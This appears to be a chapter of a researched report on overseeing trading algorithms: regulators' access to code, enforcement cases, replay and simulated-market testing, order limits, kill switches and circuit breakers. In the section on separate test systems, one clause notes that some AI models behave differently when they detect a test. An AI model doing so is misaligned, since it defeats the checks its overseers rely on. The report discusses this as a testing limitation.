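If the CFTC's staff had read the code of the fund company's selling program on the morning of 6 May 2010, they would probably have found an instruction to sell some percentage of the previous minute's volume. The user presumably entered the 9% figure and the choice to ignore price as settings with the order. The code would have shown that the program could sell without regard to price, but not that someone was about to use it that way to sell 75,000 contracts, or that hot-potato trading would later inflate the volume.

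Archived source code can also differ from the code a firm is running. It would have differed at Knight, where one server still held dormant code that staff thought they had replaced. The same code can also act differently when its data changes. At Citigroup, a missing price feed made the order system display a misleading value.

After an accident, investigators know which orders caused the trouble. They can look for the instructions that produced those orders and collect the settings and market data from that moment. Someone who reads the code beforehand has to guess which combination of circumstances will matter. That would be an enormous task for a regulator covering about 120 firms whose programs change all the time.

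### Three cases of hidden purposes and known weaknesses

It is easier for investigators to find out what a program was for. In October 2014 the SEC (2014) announced its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm, Athena Capital Research. From June to December 2009, Athena had used an algorithm called Gravy to push the closing prices of thousands of shares on NASDAQ.

NASDAQ sets closing prices in an auction and announces beforehand if buyers want more shares than sellers are offering, or the reverse. Suppose buyers want 10,000 more shares than sellers are offering. Athena promises to sell 10,000 in the auction and buys them in the ordinary market first. If its rapid buying drives the price up to $20.05 and it pays $20.02 on average, it can sell the shares in the auction for about $20.05 each and make about $300. Athena's algorithm, Gravy, did much of its trading in the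 last two seconds of the day, when its trades made up over 70% of the volume in the affected shares.

Buying shares to cover a promised sale is legal. Athena's offence was trading in order to move the price, and the SEC used the firm's pattern of trades and its emails to show that intent. After Gravy once bought only about a quarter of its target and did not move the price, a manager wrote, "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size", according to Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings First Enforcement Action For Market Manipulation Through High-Frequency Trading* (2014). The next day Gravy bought 60% of its target, as the Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law noted. Athena's chief technology officer wrote "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose" when he forwarded a NASDAQ warning about manipulating closing prices.

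The code could have shown how many shares Gravy aimed to buy and when, but the emails showed why Athena wanted that amount. The emails also suggest that records are a weak deterrent, since Athena's managers wrote them even though investigators could be expected to read them. Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC brought the case almost five years after the trading ended. White & Case's *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm* (2014) suggested that the volume of data had slowed the regulators, or that they had only recently begun looking at such firms. A firm that kept its code for five years, as the CFTC later proposed, could have been close to discarding it by then.

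The program's logic mattered much more in the Citadel Securities case. The firm handled ordinary investors' orders for their brokers, either by trading with the investor itself or by finding the shares elsewhere. It watched the official feed of best prices and bought faster, more detailed feeds directly from exchanges. The SEC (2017) examined two of the firm's algorithms that used differences between these feeds.

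FastFill acted when a direct feed showed a better price than the official one. If an investor wanted to buy and the official price was $10.01 but a direct feed showed $10.00, Citadel Securities immediately sold the shares at $10.01, often with a small discount. SmartProvide acted when the official price was better. If the official price was $10.01 and a direct feed showed $10.02, the algorithm tried for a few seconds to buy at a lower price, such as $10.00, instead of filling the order at $10.01. This worked for about 18% of the shares, but some of the other orders got a worse price than they would have without the attempt.

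Citadel Securities told some brokers in writing that a market order would trade at the best price "currently available in the marketplace". The SEC compared this statement with the algorithms' rules and found it misleading. The firm paid about $22.7 million, including interest, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC needed to prove only negligence, so it did not need evidence of intent like Athena's emails.

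An investigator with only the trading records could easily have missed the problem with FastFill, because the investor received the official best price or slightly better. Many larger orders gained from FastFill, since it filled them completely at that price. To see the conflict with the written promise, an investigator had to know that a better price on another feed had triggered the trade. The code would show that rule, as would an accurate specification. But SmartProvide used only one direct feed for many shares, so someone reading the code would also have needed to know which feeds were connected to work out when it would act.

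The SEC's January 2025 case against the hedge fund manager Two Sigma concerned a different problem, access to its investment models. The agency alleged that employees had noticed weaknesses in that access but the firm waited four years to fix them. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered a breach of a whistleblower protection rule, and voluntarily repaid $165 million to funds and accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025). It did not admit or deny the allegations.

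A model's code shows how the model turns data into investment decisions, but not necessarily who can change it. A regulator looking for weak access controls would do better to ask for a list of the people permitted to make changes and a log of the changes they made. The case against Two Sigma also depended on what its employees knew and when, which no one could learn from the code.

Code access is therefore most useful after the event, when investigators can compare the code with what the firm said it would do, such as Citadel Securities' promise to its clients. They may also need emails to establish why a programmer chose a rule, and even those may not help if an algorithm learned the rule itself. A subpoena is usually quick enough for this work, provided the firm still has the version of the code that was running, its settings and the data it received. Reg AT would have helped by requiring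 firms to preserve their code, but the CFTC withdrew that requirement together with the provision on access to code, which had caused most of the opposition.

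## Does testing before launch show how an algorithm will behave?

Testing before launch is good at finding broken code and faulty connections, but much worse at predicting how an algorithm will affect the market. A tester can watch how the program responds to particular circumstances, which someone reading the source code cannot, but the result depends on how well the test imitates a real market. One common method replays old trading data, which does not change in response to anything the algorithm does.

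Under Article 5 of RTS 6, a firm's methods must ensure that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the exchange's rules and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The algorithm must also keep working in stressed markets, and the firm must be able to switch it off if necessary. The European Commission set out several kinds of test in the regulation, and each covers only some of these requirements.

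### Connections, capacity and a separate test system

Conformance testing checks whether the program and the exchange's system process each other's messages correctly. Suppose a program orders 100 shares and the exchange reports that it has bought 40. The program should count 60 as outstanding, but if it processes the report incorrectly, it might order another 100. Firms must run these tests when they connect to an exchange, before they launch or materially update an algorithm, and after the exchange makes a material change to its systems.

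In its 2025 review, the FCA found that most firms complied with conformance testing requirements, and that some ran many more tests than the exchange required. Passing a conformance test shows that the exchange can process a program's orders, but not that the orders make sense. Exchanges had no trouble processing the orders from Citigroup's mistaken basket, for example.

Firms must do most other testing on a system separate from the one they trade with, so that a faulty program can't send real orders. They may use their own test system or one supplied by an exchange, a broker or a software vendor. Tests on a copy can miss problems in the live system. Knight could have tested its new router code perfectly and still not discovered that nobody had installed it on one of its live servers. A conventional program at least follows the same instructions in both places, but some AI models behave differently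 when they detect a test.

Capacity testing shows whether a firm's systems can cope with heavy traffic. Each year, the firm tests them at double the peak message volume of the previous six months, and its order limits and kill switch must withstand the stress too. If its busiest day in that period brought 10 million messages, it tests with 20 million. A quiet half-year makes the test easier, because a day with 50 million messages eight months ago no longer counts.

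British exchanges must be able to handle twice their highest number of messages per second in the past five years, according to Better Regulation's *Article 11 Trading venues' capacity*. Another rule reproduced by Better Regulation requires their stress tests to identify the scenarios in which their systems fail. A trading firm that passes its test at double volume does not have to find out where its own systems would fail.

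During the flash crash, trading volume was almost eight times as high as at the same time the day before, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). The previous day is a lower bar than a six-month peak, so this doesn't prove that testing at double the peak is too little, but the margin looks modest. ESMA also acknowledges that testing the whole path of a trade, from creating the order to processing it afterwards, is harder than sending a system many messages. It expects "a reasonable level of assurance" for trading volume. Even a system that passes these tests perfectly can send bad orders. Knight's router had ample capacity, and it sent millions of orders it should not have sent.

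### What happens when a firm replays old data

To see how an algorithm trades, a firm has to run it in a simulated market. In the usual method, called market replay or backtesting, the firm feeds the algorithm recorded data from a past trading day. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues explain in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) that simple versions fill each order at the last recorded price. Better versions rebuild the order book, so that a large order uses up the offers waiting there. In both, other traders' orders keep arriving almost exactly as they did that day.

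A trading program has one rule: if the price has fallen by at least two cents in the past minute, sell 1,000 shares. The firm tests it by replaying a day on which the price dropped from $30.00 to $29.98 and stayed there. Suppose that in the live market, each sale pushes the price down by two cents and no new buyers arrive.

| Minute | Price in replay | Shares sold in replay | Price in live trading | Shares sold live |
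|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30.00 | 0 | $30.00 | 0 |
| 1 | $29.98 | 1,000 | $29.98 | 1,000 |
| 2 | $29.98 | 0 | $29.96 | 1,000 |
| 3 | $29.98 | 0 | $29.94 | 1,000 |
| 4 | $29.98 | 0 | $29.92 | 1,000 |

In live trading, each sale lowers the price and triggers another sale, until the program runs out of shares or something else stops it. When the firm tests the program on recorded prices, the program sells only once, because its sales don't change those prices. Testing it on more days of recorded prices wouldn't reveal the loop.

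Now suppose the market is deeper and a sale of 1,000 shares lowers the price by only one cent. The program is safe on its own, because a one-cent fall does not trigger another sale. But if a second firm runs the same rule, the two programs sell together, the price falls by two cents, and both sell again. Each firm could have tested its program in a simulation that was perfect except for leaving out the other firm's program, and found nothing wrong. Cliff made this point about written descriptions of algorithms, and *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, makes it about studying agents one at a time.

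Replay is still useful for small orders, which hardly move the price. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) gives a rough idea of where it becomes unreliable, at least for E-mini futures. Its simulator adds the algorithm's trades to the day's volume as though they displaced no one else's. The study describes this assumption as mild when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading, but strained at 6.9%. The fund company's program of May 2010 sold the same kind of contract with a target of 9% of trading volume.

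Researchers still use replay because the alternatives are difficult. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) uses it and acknowledges that its replay omits how other participants adjust their quotes.

### Simulated traders that react

The alternative to replaying recorded market data is to fill the simulation with artificial traders that respond to what they see. Balch and colleagues compared the two methods by placing one large order in each. In replay, the price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, returning fully after sales but not after purchases. The interactive version used 100 simple traders that placed partly random orders based on their estimates of the share's value. They ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, with and without the large order, so any difference came from that order. In the interactive version, the price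 settled at a new level.

The two experiments used orders of different sizes, so the results don't show how far replay underestimates the effect. They do show that an order can seem to have a lasting effect in one simulator but not in another. Nobody can run the same comparison on a real market, because each trading day happens only once. Balch and colleagues thought the interactive result fitted existing theories better, but did not claim that their artificial traders were realistic.

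Recent simulators stay much closer to real data. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, used two years of records for four American shares priced at around $30. Their simulator measures the gap between the best buying and selling prices and the balance between the orders waiting there. It then picks the next event at random, weighted by how often each event occurred in similar situations. It also tracks recent trades and makes sales more likely after heavy buying, so when a large buyer pushes the price up, some of the rise later fades.

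Including a trading strategy's own effect on the market changed simulation results considerably. One strategy earned more the larger the position it could build up when the simulation ignored this effect, but its profits levelled off or fell beyond a certain position size when the simulation included it. A firm that tested only without the effect would have set too large a position limit.

The simulator reproduced the usual mix of orders, average volatility and ordinary five-minute price changes well, but it produced too few very large price moves. It also leaves out trades that use up several price levels at once, which are rare in these shares, and its data exclude the first and last half-hour of each day. These omissions are sensible for estimating everyday trading costs but are serious gaps in a safety test, since orders that swept through the order book produced the worst prices of the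 flash crash.

Other researchers train neural networks to generate the orders. In *TradeFM*, Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026) trained a model at J.P. Morgan on billions of records covering more than 9,000 American shares. The model predicts the next order, a simulated exchange processes it, and the model receives the new state of the market. The resulting prices had several features of real ones, including frequent large moves and turbulent periods that cluster together. For heavily traded shares, each run covered only about two to five minutes of market time. The researchers name stress testing as a possible use but have not yet validated the model for it.

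A market can look realistic until somebody places a large order in it. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, tested for this by inserting parent orders of 100 child orders into five neural models of five NASDAQ shares. They compared the reaction with a regularity that researchers have found in many real markets, the square-root law:

price change = σ × Y × (Q / V)^β, where β ≈ 0.5

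Here σ is the share's daily volatility, Q the size of the parent order, V the day's trading volume and Y a constant of about 0.5. For a share with 2% daily volatility, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.1%. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as much, because new orders arrive to replace those it uses up.

All five models reacted to the orders on every share, while a pure replay did not react at all. This is progress, since nobody had trained the models to react. But they reacted too strongly. For the chipmaker AMD, Y was four to seventeen times its usual value, and for the one share missing from the training data it was roughly 25 to 100 times too high. The exponent β was also above 0.5 in every case. One model had a β of 0.9 on AMD, which means that an order four times as large moves the price about 3.5 times as much.

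After an order moves the price, real markets typically reverse a third of the move within one or two times the order's duration, and about half by ten times. The models showed no credible recovery. Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute this to short memory, because the models use the previous 500 to 4,000 messages as context, while one of the test orders in AMD takes about 40,000 messages to execute. They call the current models "unsuitable as environments for execution agents".

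A simulator that exaggerates how prices react to a large order can hide the danger of selling too fast, even though the exaggeration might seem to make a firm more cautious. If simulated prices never recover, an algorithm gains little by waiting between child orders, and a program that sells too fast may look no worse than a patient one. The fund company's program would have passed that comparison. The models that best imitated ordinary trading were not reliably better at simulating the reaction to a large order, so a firm can't choose a simulator by how lifelike its data look.

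### How trading firms test in practice

Of the ten firms the FCA reviewed, some stress-tested their algorithms with invented scenarios, some replayed turbulent periods from the past, and others did both. Historical episodes contain details nobody would think to invent, but they can't show how an algorithm would handle conditions worse than any on record, which invented scenarios can include. Some firms quickly added new episodes of market stress to their test data. At others, the simulations were unsophisticated or did not seem to cover a wide range of conditions, and some tested without a written policy. The FCA did not report how many firms simulated other traders' reactions.

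Most firms tested their own algorithms on their own systems, but those that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations. RTS 6 allows firms to use a vendor's test system, but the vendor may not know how each customer will use the product. A vendor that tests a selling algorithm only with a minimum price learns little about how the algorithm will behave when a customer sets it to ignore price.

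Some firms tested mainly whether an algorithm worked, and considered misconduct more thoroughly only when they checked completed trades for signs of market abuse. Athena's Gravy algorithm shows why that is too late. It did what its owners wanted, so an ordinary functional test would have found no fault. A tester who measured its share of trading in the last two seconds of the day could have noticed the problem before it moved any closing prices.

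The most realistic test is a small amount of real trading. Article 8 of RTS 6 requires a firm to set limits before launch on the number of products and exchanges, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of the strategy's positions. The FCA found that firms launched algorithms slowly and in stages, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Many firms fully reviewed an established algorithm again before using it in another market.

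Pilot trades involve real competitors and the firm's live systems, so they can expose problems that don't appear in a simulation. But they are kept small for safety, which limits what they can reveal. In the example above, a pilot order for 100 shares would barely move the price, so the selling loop would not start. A firm has to increase the size gradually and measure how far prices move at each step. Even then, the market may never come under stress during the launch.

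### When a tested algorithm changes

A test result applies to the version the firm tested. Article 11 of RTS 6 requires a designated person to review every material change in advance, with larger changes reviewed in proportionately greater depth. The firm must also tell traders, compliance staff and risk managers about changes in how its systems work. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA listed changes after which it considers it good practice for firms to consider retesting.

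| What changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity |
| Execution | Order types, the slicing of orders, routing |
| Scope | New products, exchanges or asset classes |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill switch logic, alert triggers |
| Outside dependencies | Suppliers, data feeds, trading systems, access to the market |
| Learning components | Retraining or modifying a machine learning model |

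The list works well for changes that somebody decides to make on a particular day, but less well for recalibration, the routine adjustment of an algorithm's settings to recent data. ESMA's warning about small changes that add up refers to recalibration. If a firm raises a setting by 2% a week, after a year the setting is 2.8 times its original value.

The effect can also be sudden. The earlier program that sells 1,000 shares after a two-cent fall is safe at launch in the deeper market, where such a sale lowers the price by one cent. If the firm increases the order size by 2% a week, and the effect on the price grows in proportion, the order passes 2,000 shares in week 36. Each sale then lowers the price by two cents and triggers another. A reviewer who looked only at that week's change would have had no reason to object, because it was the same 2% increase as in every other week.

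A simple remedy is to compare each setting with its value at the last full test instead of last week's value. If the firm retests whenever a setting has moved by 10%, this program goes back for testing in the fifth week. The firm would also have to check the combined effect of changes to several settings. If an algorithm's orders become 9% larger and 9% more frequent, it trades almost 19% more, although neither setting has reached the threshold.

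An algorithm can also become dangerous without any change to its code or settings when other traders leave the market or adopt similar strategies. ESMA expects firms to retest their pre-trade controls after a major change in market conditions, but it lists only changes to the algorithm and its surrounding systems and services as reasons to retest the algorithm itself. Some FCA-supervised firms ran simulations frequently, not only before launches and material changes. If the simulations use up-to-date market data, firms have a chance to notice such a shift before the yearly validation that RTS 6 requires.

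## Do order limits and kill switches work when nobody understands the fault?

Order limits, kill switches and circuit breakers can stop a misbehaving algorithm even when nobody knows what is wrong with it. A cap of 10,000 shares blocks an order for a million shares whether the cause is a typing error, old code or a reckless trader. But choosing a good cap requires knowing what the algorithm is meant to do. The table lists these controls in the order a runaway algorithm would usually reach them.

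| Control | Who can trigger it | How fast it acts | What it depends on knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade controls | Automatic | Before the order leaves the firm | The order and the limit |
| Real-time monitoring | The trader and independent risk staff | An alert within five seconds, then as fast as people react | How the algorithm normally trades |
| The firm's kill switch | Authorised staff, or a preset trigger | At once, after somebody decides | Which orders to cancel |
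| Cut-off by a broker or exchange | The broker or exchange, sometimes at the request of others | Often only after trades have taken place | The firm's orders and trades on that market |
| Circuit breakers | Automatic, for everyone | Once prices have moved a set distance | Prices |

### Limits inside the firm

Article 15 of RTS 6 requires firms to check every order before it reaches an exchange. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA lists five controls it expects firms to set for each product they trade by algorithm. A price collar blocks orders priced too far from the market. Separate caps limit an order's value and its volume, because 10,000 shares might be worth $20,000 or $20 million. A message limit restricts how many new orders, changes and cancellations a firm can send to an exchange. An execution throttle switches the trading system off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and a designated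 member of staff must turn it back on.

These controls work only where somebody has set them. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from the futures industry's trade body, recommends that systems refuse all orders in a product by default if nobody has set a size limit for it. Forgetting to set a limit then blocks trading in that product instead of leaving order sizes uncapped.

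Under ESMA's definition of a hard block, a trader must not be able to get past it by changing the limit, getting someone else's consent or slicing the blocked order into smaller ones. To catch slicing, the firm has to add up a trader's orders. Otherwise, under a cap of 50,000 shares, a trader whose order for 80,000 was blocked could send two orders for 40,000. In exceptional circumstances, however, RTS 6 lets a firm submit a particular blocked order after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

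ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, set at lower thresholds to warn the trader and the monitoring staff before an order reaches a hard block. It suggests making traders put some effort into overriding one, such as retyping the order's details. At Citigroup, where a trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click, retyping the order might have helped the trader notice the number in the wrong box.

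### A loop that passes the usual checks

Suppose a client wants to buy 10,000 shares at about $20, and an execution algorithm splits this parent order into child orders of 100 shares each, so 100 child orders should complete it. Because of a fault, the algorithm does not record the shares it has bought, and it sends 1,000 child orders before somebody stops it. The firm has now bought $2 million of shares for a client who wanted $200,000.

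| Check | Limit | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the parent order | 50,000 shares | 10,000 shares | Passes |
| Size of each child order | 500 shares | 100 shares | Passes |
| Price of each child order | Within 2% of the market | At the market price | Passes |
| Running total of child orders | 10,000 shares | 10,100 shares at the 101st order | Blocks the 101st order |

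The parent order was correct, and each child order was small and sensibly priced, so only the running total shows that something is wrong. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the parent order, each child order and the cumulative total of the child orders. With a limit on the cumulative total, the firm buys the 10,000 shares the client wanted and then stops.

The control should count the shares already bought plus those in orders that are still open. Execution algorithms often cancel an unfilled child order and send it again at a better price, so a control that counted both orders could stop a working algorithm halfway through. The control also needs its own count, separate from the algorithm's, because the algorithm's count is what has failed, as it had in Knight's old code.

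An execution throttle could also end the loop, but somebody would have to pick the number of orders it allows. A throttle set at 150 child orders would let the algorithm buy 15,000 shares, and it would interrupt a legitimate order that needed 200. The running total is easier to set because its limit comes from the parent order. A market maker has no parent order, so the firm must decide how large a position its algorithm may build up. FIA recommends counting open orders towards that limit. If the limit is 5,000 shares, an algorithm that holds 4,000 and has open orders to buy another 800 could not send an order for 300 more.

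### Limits set too high

Even a hard block won't stop a mistaken order if the limit is set too high. The American broker Merrill Lynch caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014 because its limits were too high to stop mistaken orders, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). Markets Media reported that Merrill allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that typically traded about 79,000 shares a day, which made the limit more than 60 times the usual daily volume.

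These controls were hard blocks, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, so no trader had to override anything. The disruptions included 99% falls in two companies' shares and a drop of almost 3% in Google's in less than a second, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC fines Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for lapses causing mini-flash crashes* (2016). After the SEC began investigating, Merrill cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000.

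Merrill could have chosen better limits without understanding any fault in its systems. It needed to know how many shares usually traded in a day and how large an order each desk might reasonably send. ESMA now expects trading, risk and compliance staff to set hard limits together, and to consider the product's liquidity and volatility, the type of trading and the full range of signals an algorithm might act on, including those from AI models. A cap on order size works the same way on a neural network's orders as on any others, but it is harder to set if nobody can say how large the network's legitimate orders might become.

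ESMA wants firms to use their counts of blocked and flagged orders when they review their limits, but a count alone doesn't show whether a limit is set well. Suppose a firm's largest order in a year was a legitimate one for 40,000 shares. A limit of 50,000 and a limit of 5 million would both produce a count of zero blocked orders, although the first is sensible and the second would stop almost nothing. The firm can tell them apart by comparing each limit with the orders that passed. A high count could come from a faulty algorithm, a careless trader or a limit that is too tight, and somebody has to look at the blocked orders to find out which.

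### Monitoring by the trader and by someone else

Some trouble develops without any single order breaking a limit, so firms also have to watch trading as it happens. Article 16 of RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function to do this. ESMA does not regard the head of the trading desk as independent, because the traders' results are also the head's. It also doubts that IT staff would have the authority and tools to challenge a trader.

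The European Commission requires the monitoring system to produce alerts within five seconds of an event. At Knight's average pace in 2012, a router could make about 7,500 trades and add over $12 million to its positions in that time. That increase is tolerable if somebody acts on the alert, but each further minute would add $150 million. A fast alert helps only if the staff who receive it know what to do and are allowed to do it. ESMA expects written procedures for the likely cases, such as an algorithm that triggers several soft blocks in a row. The response can be narrow, such as stopping one algorithm in one product.

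Monitoring trading takes more knowledge than applying an order limit. Monitoring staff are looking for trading that nobody anticipated, so they must know roughly what the algorithm was supposed to do that day. They also need accurate positions. If the trading system's record of its own trades is wrong, any screen that relies on that record will be wrong too. RTS 6 requires firms to compare their own records with those of exchanges and brokers, in real time if the exchanges and brokers supply theirs in real time. Many exchanges offer a "drop copy", a duplicate report of each trade sent by a separate route, which makes this comparison possible.

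### Who presses the kill switch?

According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), one decision must be enough for a firm to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately, but the firm does not need a single button that cancels every order in every market. The trading software company CQG built a page for this purpose. Its *Emergency Controls* explains that users can cancel orders by customer, trader, product or algorithm, and must confirm the request before it takes effect.

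Article 12 of RTS 6 only requires firms to be able to cancel orders that have not yet traded. Cancelling those orders achieves little against an algorithm that sends hundreds of new ones a second, unless something also blocks the algorithm. Article 14 requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and to test them every year. Neither step reverses completed trades.

The harder problem is getting somebody to act in time. A person who stops a firm's trading immediately loses the firm business and has to justify that loss to colleagues and clients. If the decision was right, nobody sees the larger loss it prevented. Waiting another minute to find the cause can seem prudent each time. At an SEC roundtable in October 2012, a participant called the choice to stop processing orders a "commercial" decision for each firm. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, disagreed because a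 firm's errors also affect the market and investors' confidence in it, according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012).

A preset trigger avoids the hesitation, but many at the roundtable distrusted it. Lou Steinberg of the broker TD Ameritrade wanted exchanges to talk to a firm about unusual trading before cutting it off, since an automatic stop could itself destabilise the market. SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry's lobby group, reports that panellists also wanted time for explanation before a switch stopped trading. Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be better. She had the stronger case for a failure like Knight's, because Knight's staff spent 45 minutes looking for an explanation, and talking to the exchange would have helped only if trading had stopped first.

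Steinberg's worry makes more sense for half-finished trades. Suppose an arbitrage program buys $10 million of index futures and starts selling the matching shares. If somebody presses the switch after it has sold $4 million of shares, the firm is left with $6 million of unhedged futures. A 2% fall in the market would cost it about $120,000. FIA describes switches that still let through orders that reduce risk, which would allow the firm to finish the hedge. But whoever runs the switch must see both sides of the trade. A stock exchange sees only that the firm is selling more and more shares, so it might block the orders that would make the firm safer.

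A market maker's sudden exit can also hurt other traders. On 6 May 2010, the worst prices in individual shares came after many market makers had withdrawn. One firm's exit from a busy market should do little harm, and a market maker with faulty software may be offering bad prices anyway. The danger is greater if many firms set similar triggers and a sharp price move activates them all at once. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and ESMA recommends gradual shutdown procedures. A gradual exit is reasonable when the algorithm is working properly and the problem is in the market, but it is too slow when the algorithm is sending thousands of mistaken orders.

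### A switch outside the failing system

A kill switch that runs on the same servers as the algorithm may fail with it. *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight* (Flanagan, 2012) reports that Michael Chin argued, days after Knight's accident, that monitoring must sit outside the trading system. The argument is sound, although Chin had a commercial interest in it. His company, Mantara, sold a hardware switch that cut the network connection between the firm and the market.

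Cutting the connection stops new orders but leaves old ones in the exchange's order book, where others can still trade with them. Many exchanges therefore offer to cancel a firm's open orders automatically when they lose contact with it. FIA wants this service to be optional because it can also add risk. For example, a brief network fault could cancel orders that a firm was relying on as a hedge. Traders who connect through a broker usually don't get this protection and may have to phone the broker to cancel their orders. FIA also recommends that exchanges provide a separate channel through which a firm can see and cancel its orders when its own system has failed.

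FIA regards the kill switch as a last resort that good pre-trade controls might make redundant. That may be true if all of a firm's limits are well chosen and working, but Knight, Merrill and Citigroup each had limits that let mistaken orders through. Little public evidence shows how often firms use their kill switches or how well they work. FIA writes that the industry's risk controls have proved effective when firms used them, but FIA is a trade body assessing its own members. There is stronger public evidence that automatic limits work, since Citigroup's hard blocks removed more than half of the mistaken basket before it could trade.

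### Brokers and exchanges

If a firm does not stop its own trading, its broker may be able to. A European broker that lets clients trade through its market access must run its own controls on their orders, and only the broker may change those controls. FIA adds that a client should never be able to undo a kill switch that its broker has triggered.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member can send per second. An exchange must be able to suspend a member on its own initiative or at the request of the regulator, the member or the firm that guarantees the member's trades. It must also be able to cancel a member's orders if the member is technically unable to cancel them, if the order book contains mistaken duplicates, or after a suspension. An exchange can detect duplicate orders without knowing anything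 about the program that sent them.

Eight weeks after Knight's accident, US exchanges and large trading firms proposed a stronger automatic stop. In a letter to the SEC, the Industry Working Group (2012) observed that circuit breakers had not halted the trading because prices had not moved far enough overall, although a few dozen stocks had moved sharply. The group wanted every exchange to measure each member's exposure and shut off that member's trading at a preset limit. The exchange would let the firm back only after an authorised person confirmed by voice that it was ready.

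The proposed measure adds up the size of a firm's position in each stock, whether the firm has bought or sold. If a firm has bought $600 of one stock and sold $400 of another that it does not own, its exposure is $1,000. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion short, so its exposure would have been $6.65 billion. A measure that subtracted the shares sold from the shares bought would have shown only $350 million.

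Each exchange's limit would have covered only the trading on that exchange, however. Suppose a firm builds up positions at Knight's pace, spread evenly over ten exchanges with a limit of $100 million on each. It would reach the limits after nearly seven minutes, with $1 billion of unwanted positions. That is far better than what happened to Knight, but the firm would reach a single limit of $100 million across all exchanges after 40 seconds. The group suggested studying whether the clearing house, which receives trades from every exchange, could run such a control in the longer term.

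The exchanges later told the SEC that they were working towards a consensus on a kill switch, according to Global Custodian's *Exchanges Address SEC Concerns on Technology Glitches*. Nasdaq introduced one in March 2014, but made it optional. Under the rule published by the SEC (2014), each firm could choose its own exposure limit, change it during the day and receive emails at 50%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95% of it. If a firm exceeded its limit, Nasdaq cancelled its open orders and refused new ones. The firm then had to explain what had triggered the switch and why it was safe to resume. Requiring the explanation at this point is sensible, because trading can stop before the firm understands the fault.

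The switch does not cancel certain auction orders just before the market opens or closes. Nasdaq describes it as a "best efforts" process that acts after trades have happened, counts each of the company's three American stock markets separately and excludes orders sent on to other exchanges. Because firms choose their own limits, a firm could repeat Merrill's mistake. Members of one options exchange can also trigger a kill switch by sending the exchange a message, according to the Federal Register (2019).

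### Halting the whole market

Circuit breakers require the least knowledge of the fault, because they respond only to prices. Since 2013, the American "limit up-limit down" system has set a moving price band for each share. For most large companies, the band extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. No trade can take place outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, the exchanges pause trading in the share for five minutes. If such a share has averaged $30, it cannot trade below $28.50, so a seller can no longer end up with a stub quote of one cent.

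A separate breaker covers the whole stock market. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. From 1988 to the start of 2020, a market-wide breaker halted American trading only once, in October 1997. Four more halts came within ten days in March 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

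A trading halt gives buyers time to return and sellers time to reconsider, but investors who expect to be locked in may sell before it starts. If the index is down 4.8% and trading will stop at 5%, someone who meant to sell gradually over the afternoon has a reason to sell everything now. That selling makes the halt more likely, a pattern economists call the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known example. The country's circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index, and for the rest of the day after 7%. On 4 January, the breaker's first day, the index reached the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January trading stopped at 9:42 a.m., resumed after 15 minutes and ended for the day at 9:58, after the market had been open for about 13 minutes in total. The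 regulator suspended the breaker that evening and said it had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, compares minute-by-minute index futures trading during those four days with the ten trading days before. It looks for jumps, which are sudden price moves too large for the market's current volatility to explain. There were 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes (0.48%) before the breaker and 10 in 624 minutes (1.60%) while it was in force. The average jump was also more than twice as large while the breaker was in force.

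Jumps also became more likely as the index approached the 5% threshold. The team found no such pattern in a period without a breaker, even though the index moved far enough to have triggered one. Ordinary volatility and the chance of a further price fall did not rise near the threshold, so the magnet effect appeared only in jumps. Trading rose from an average of 52 contracts a minute to 81, while the orders waiting in the book stayed about the same, which fits a rush to trade before the halt.

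Ten jumps in four days are not much evidence, and nobody can know how far the market would have fallen without the breaker. Jian and colleagues also cite earlier studies of other markets that found no magnet effect. Kim, Suardi and Zhao were similarly critical in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluding that the halts on the two days delayed the market's adjustment to new information and added to volatility.

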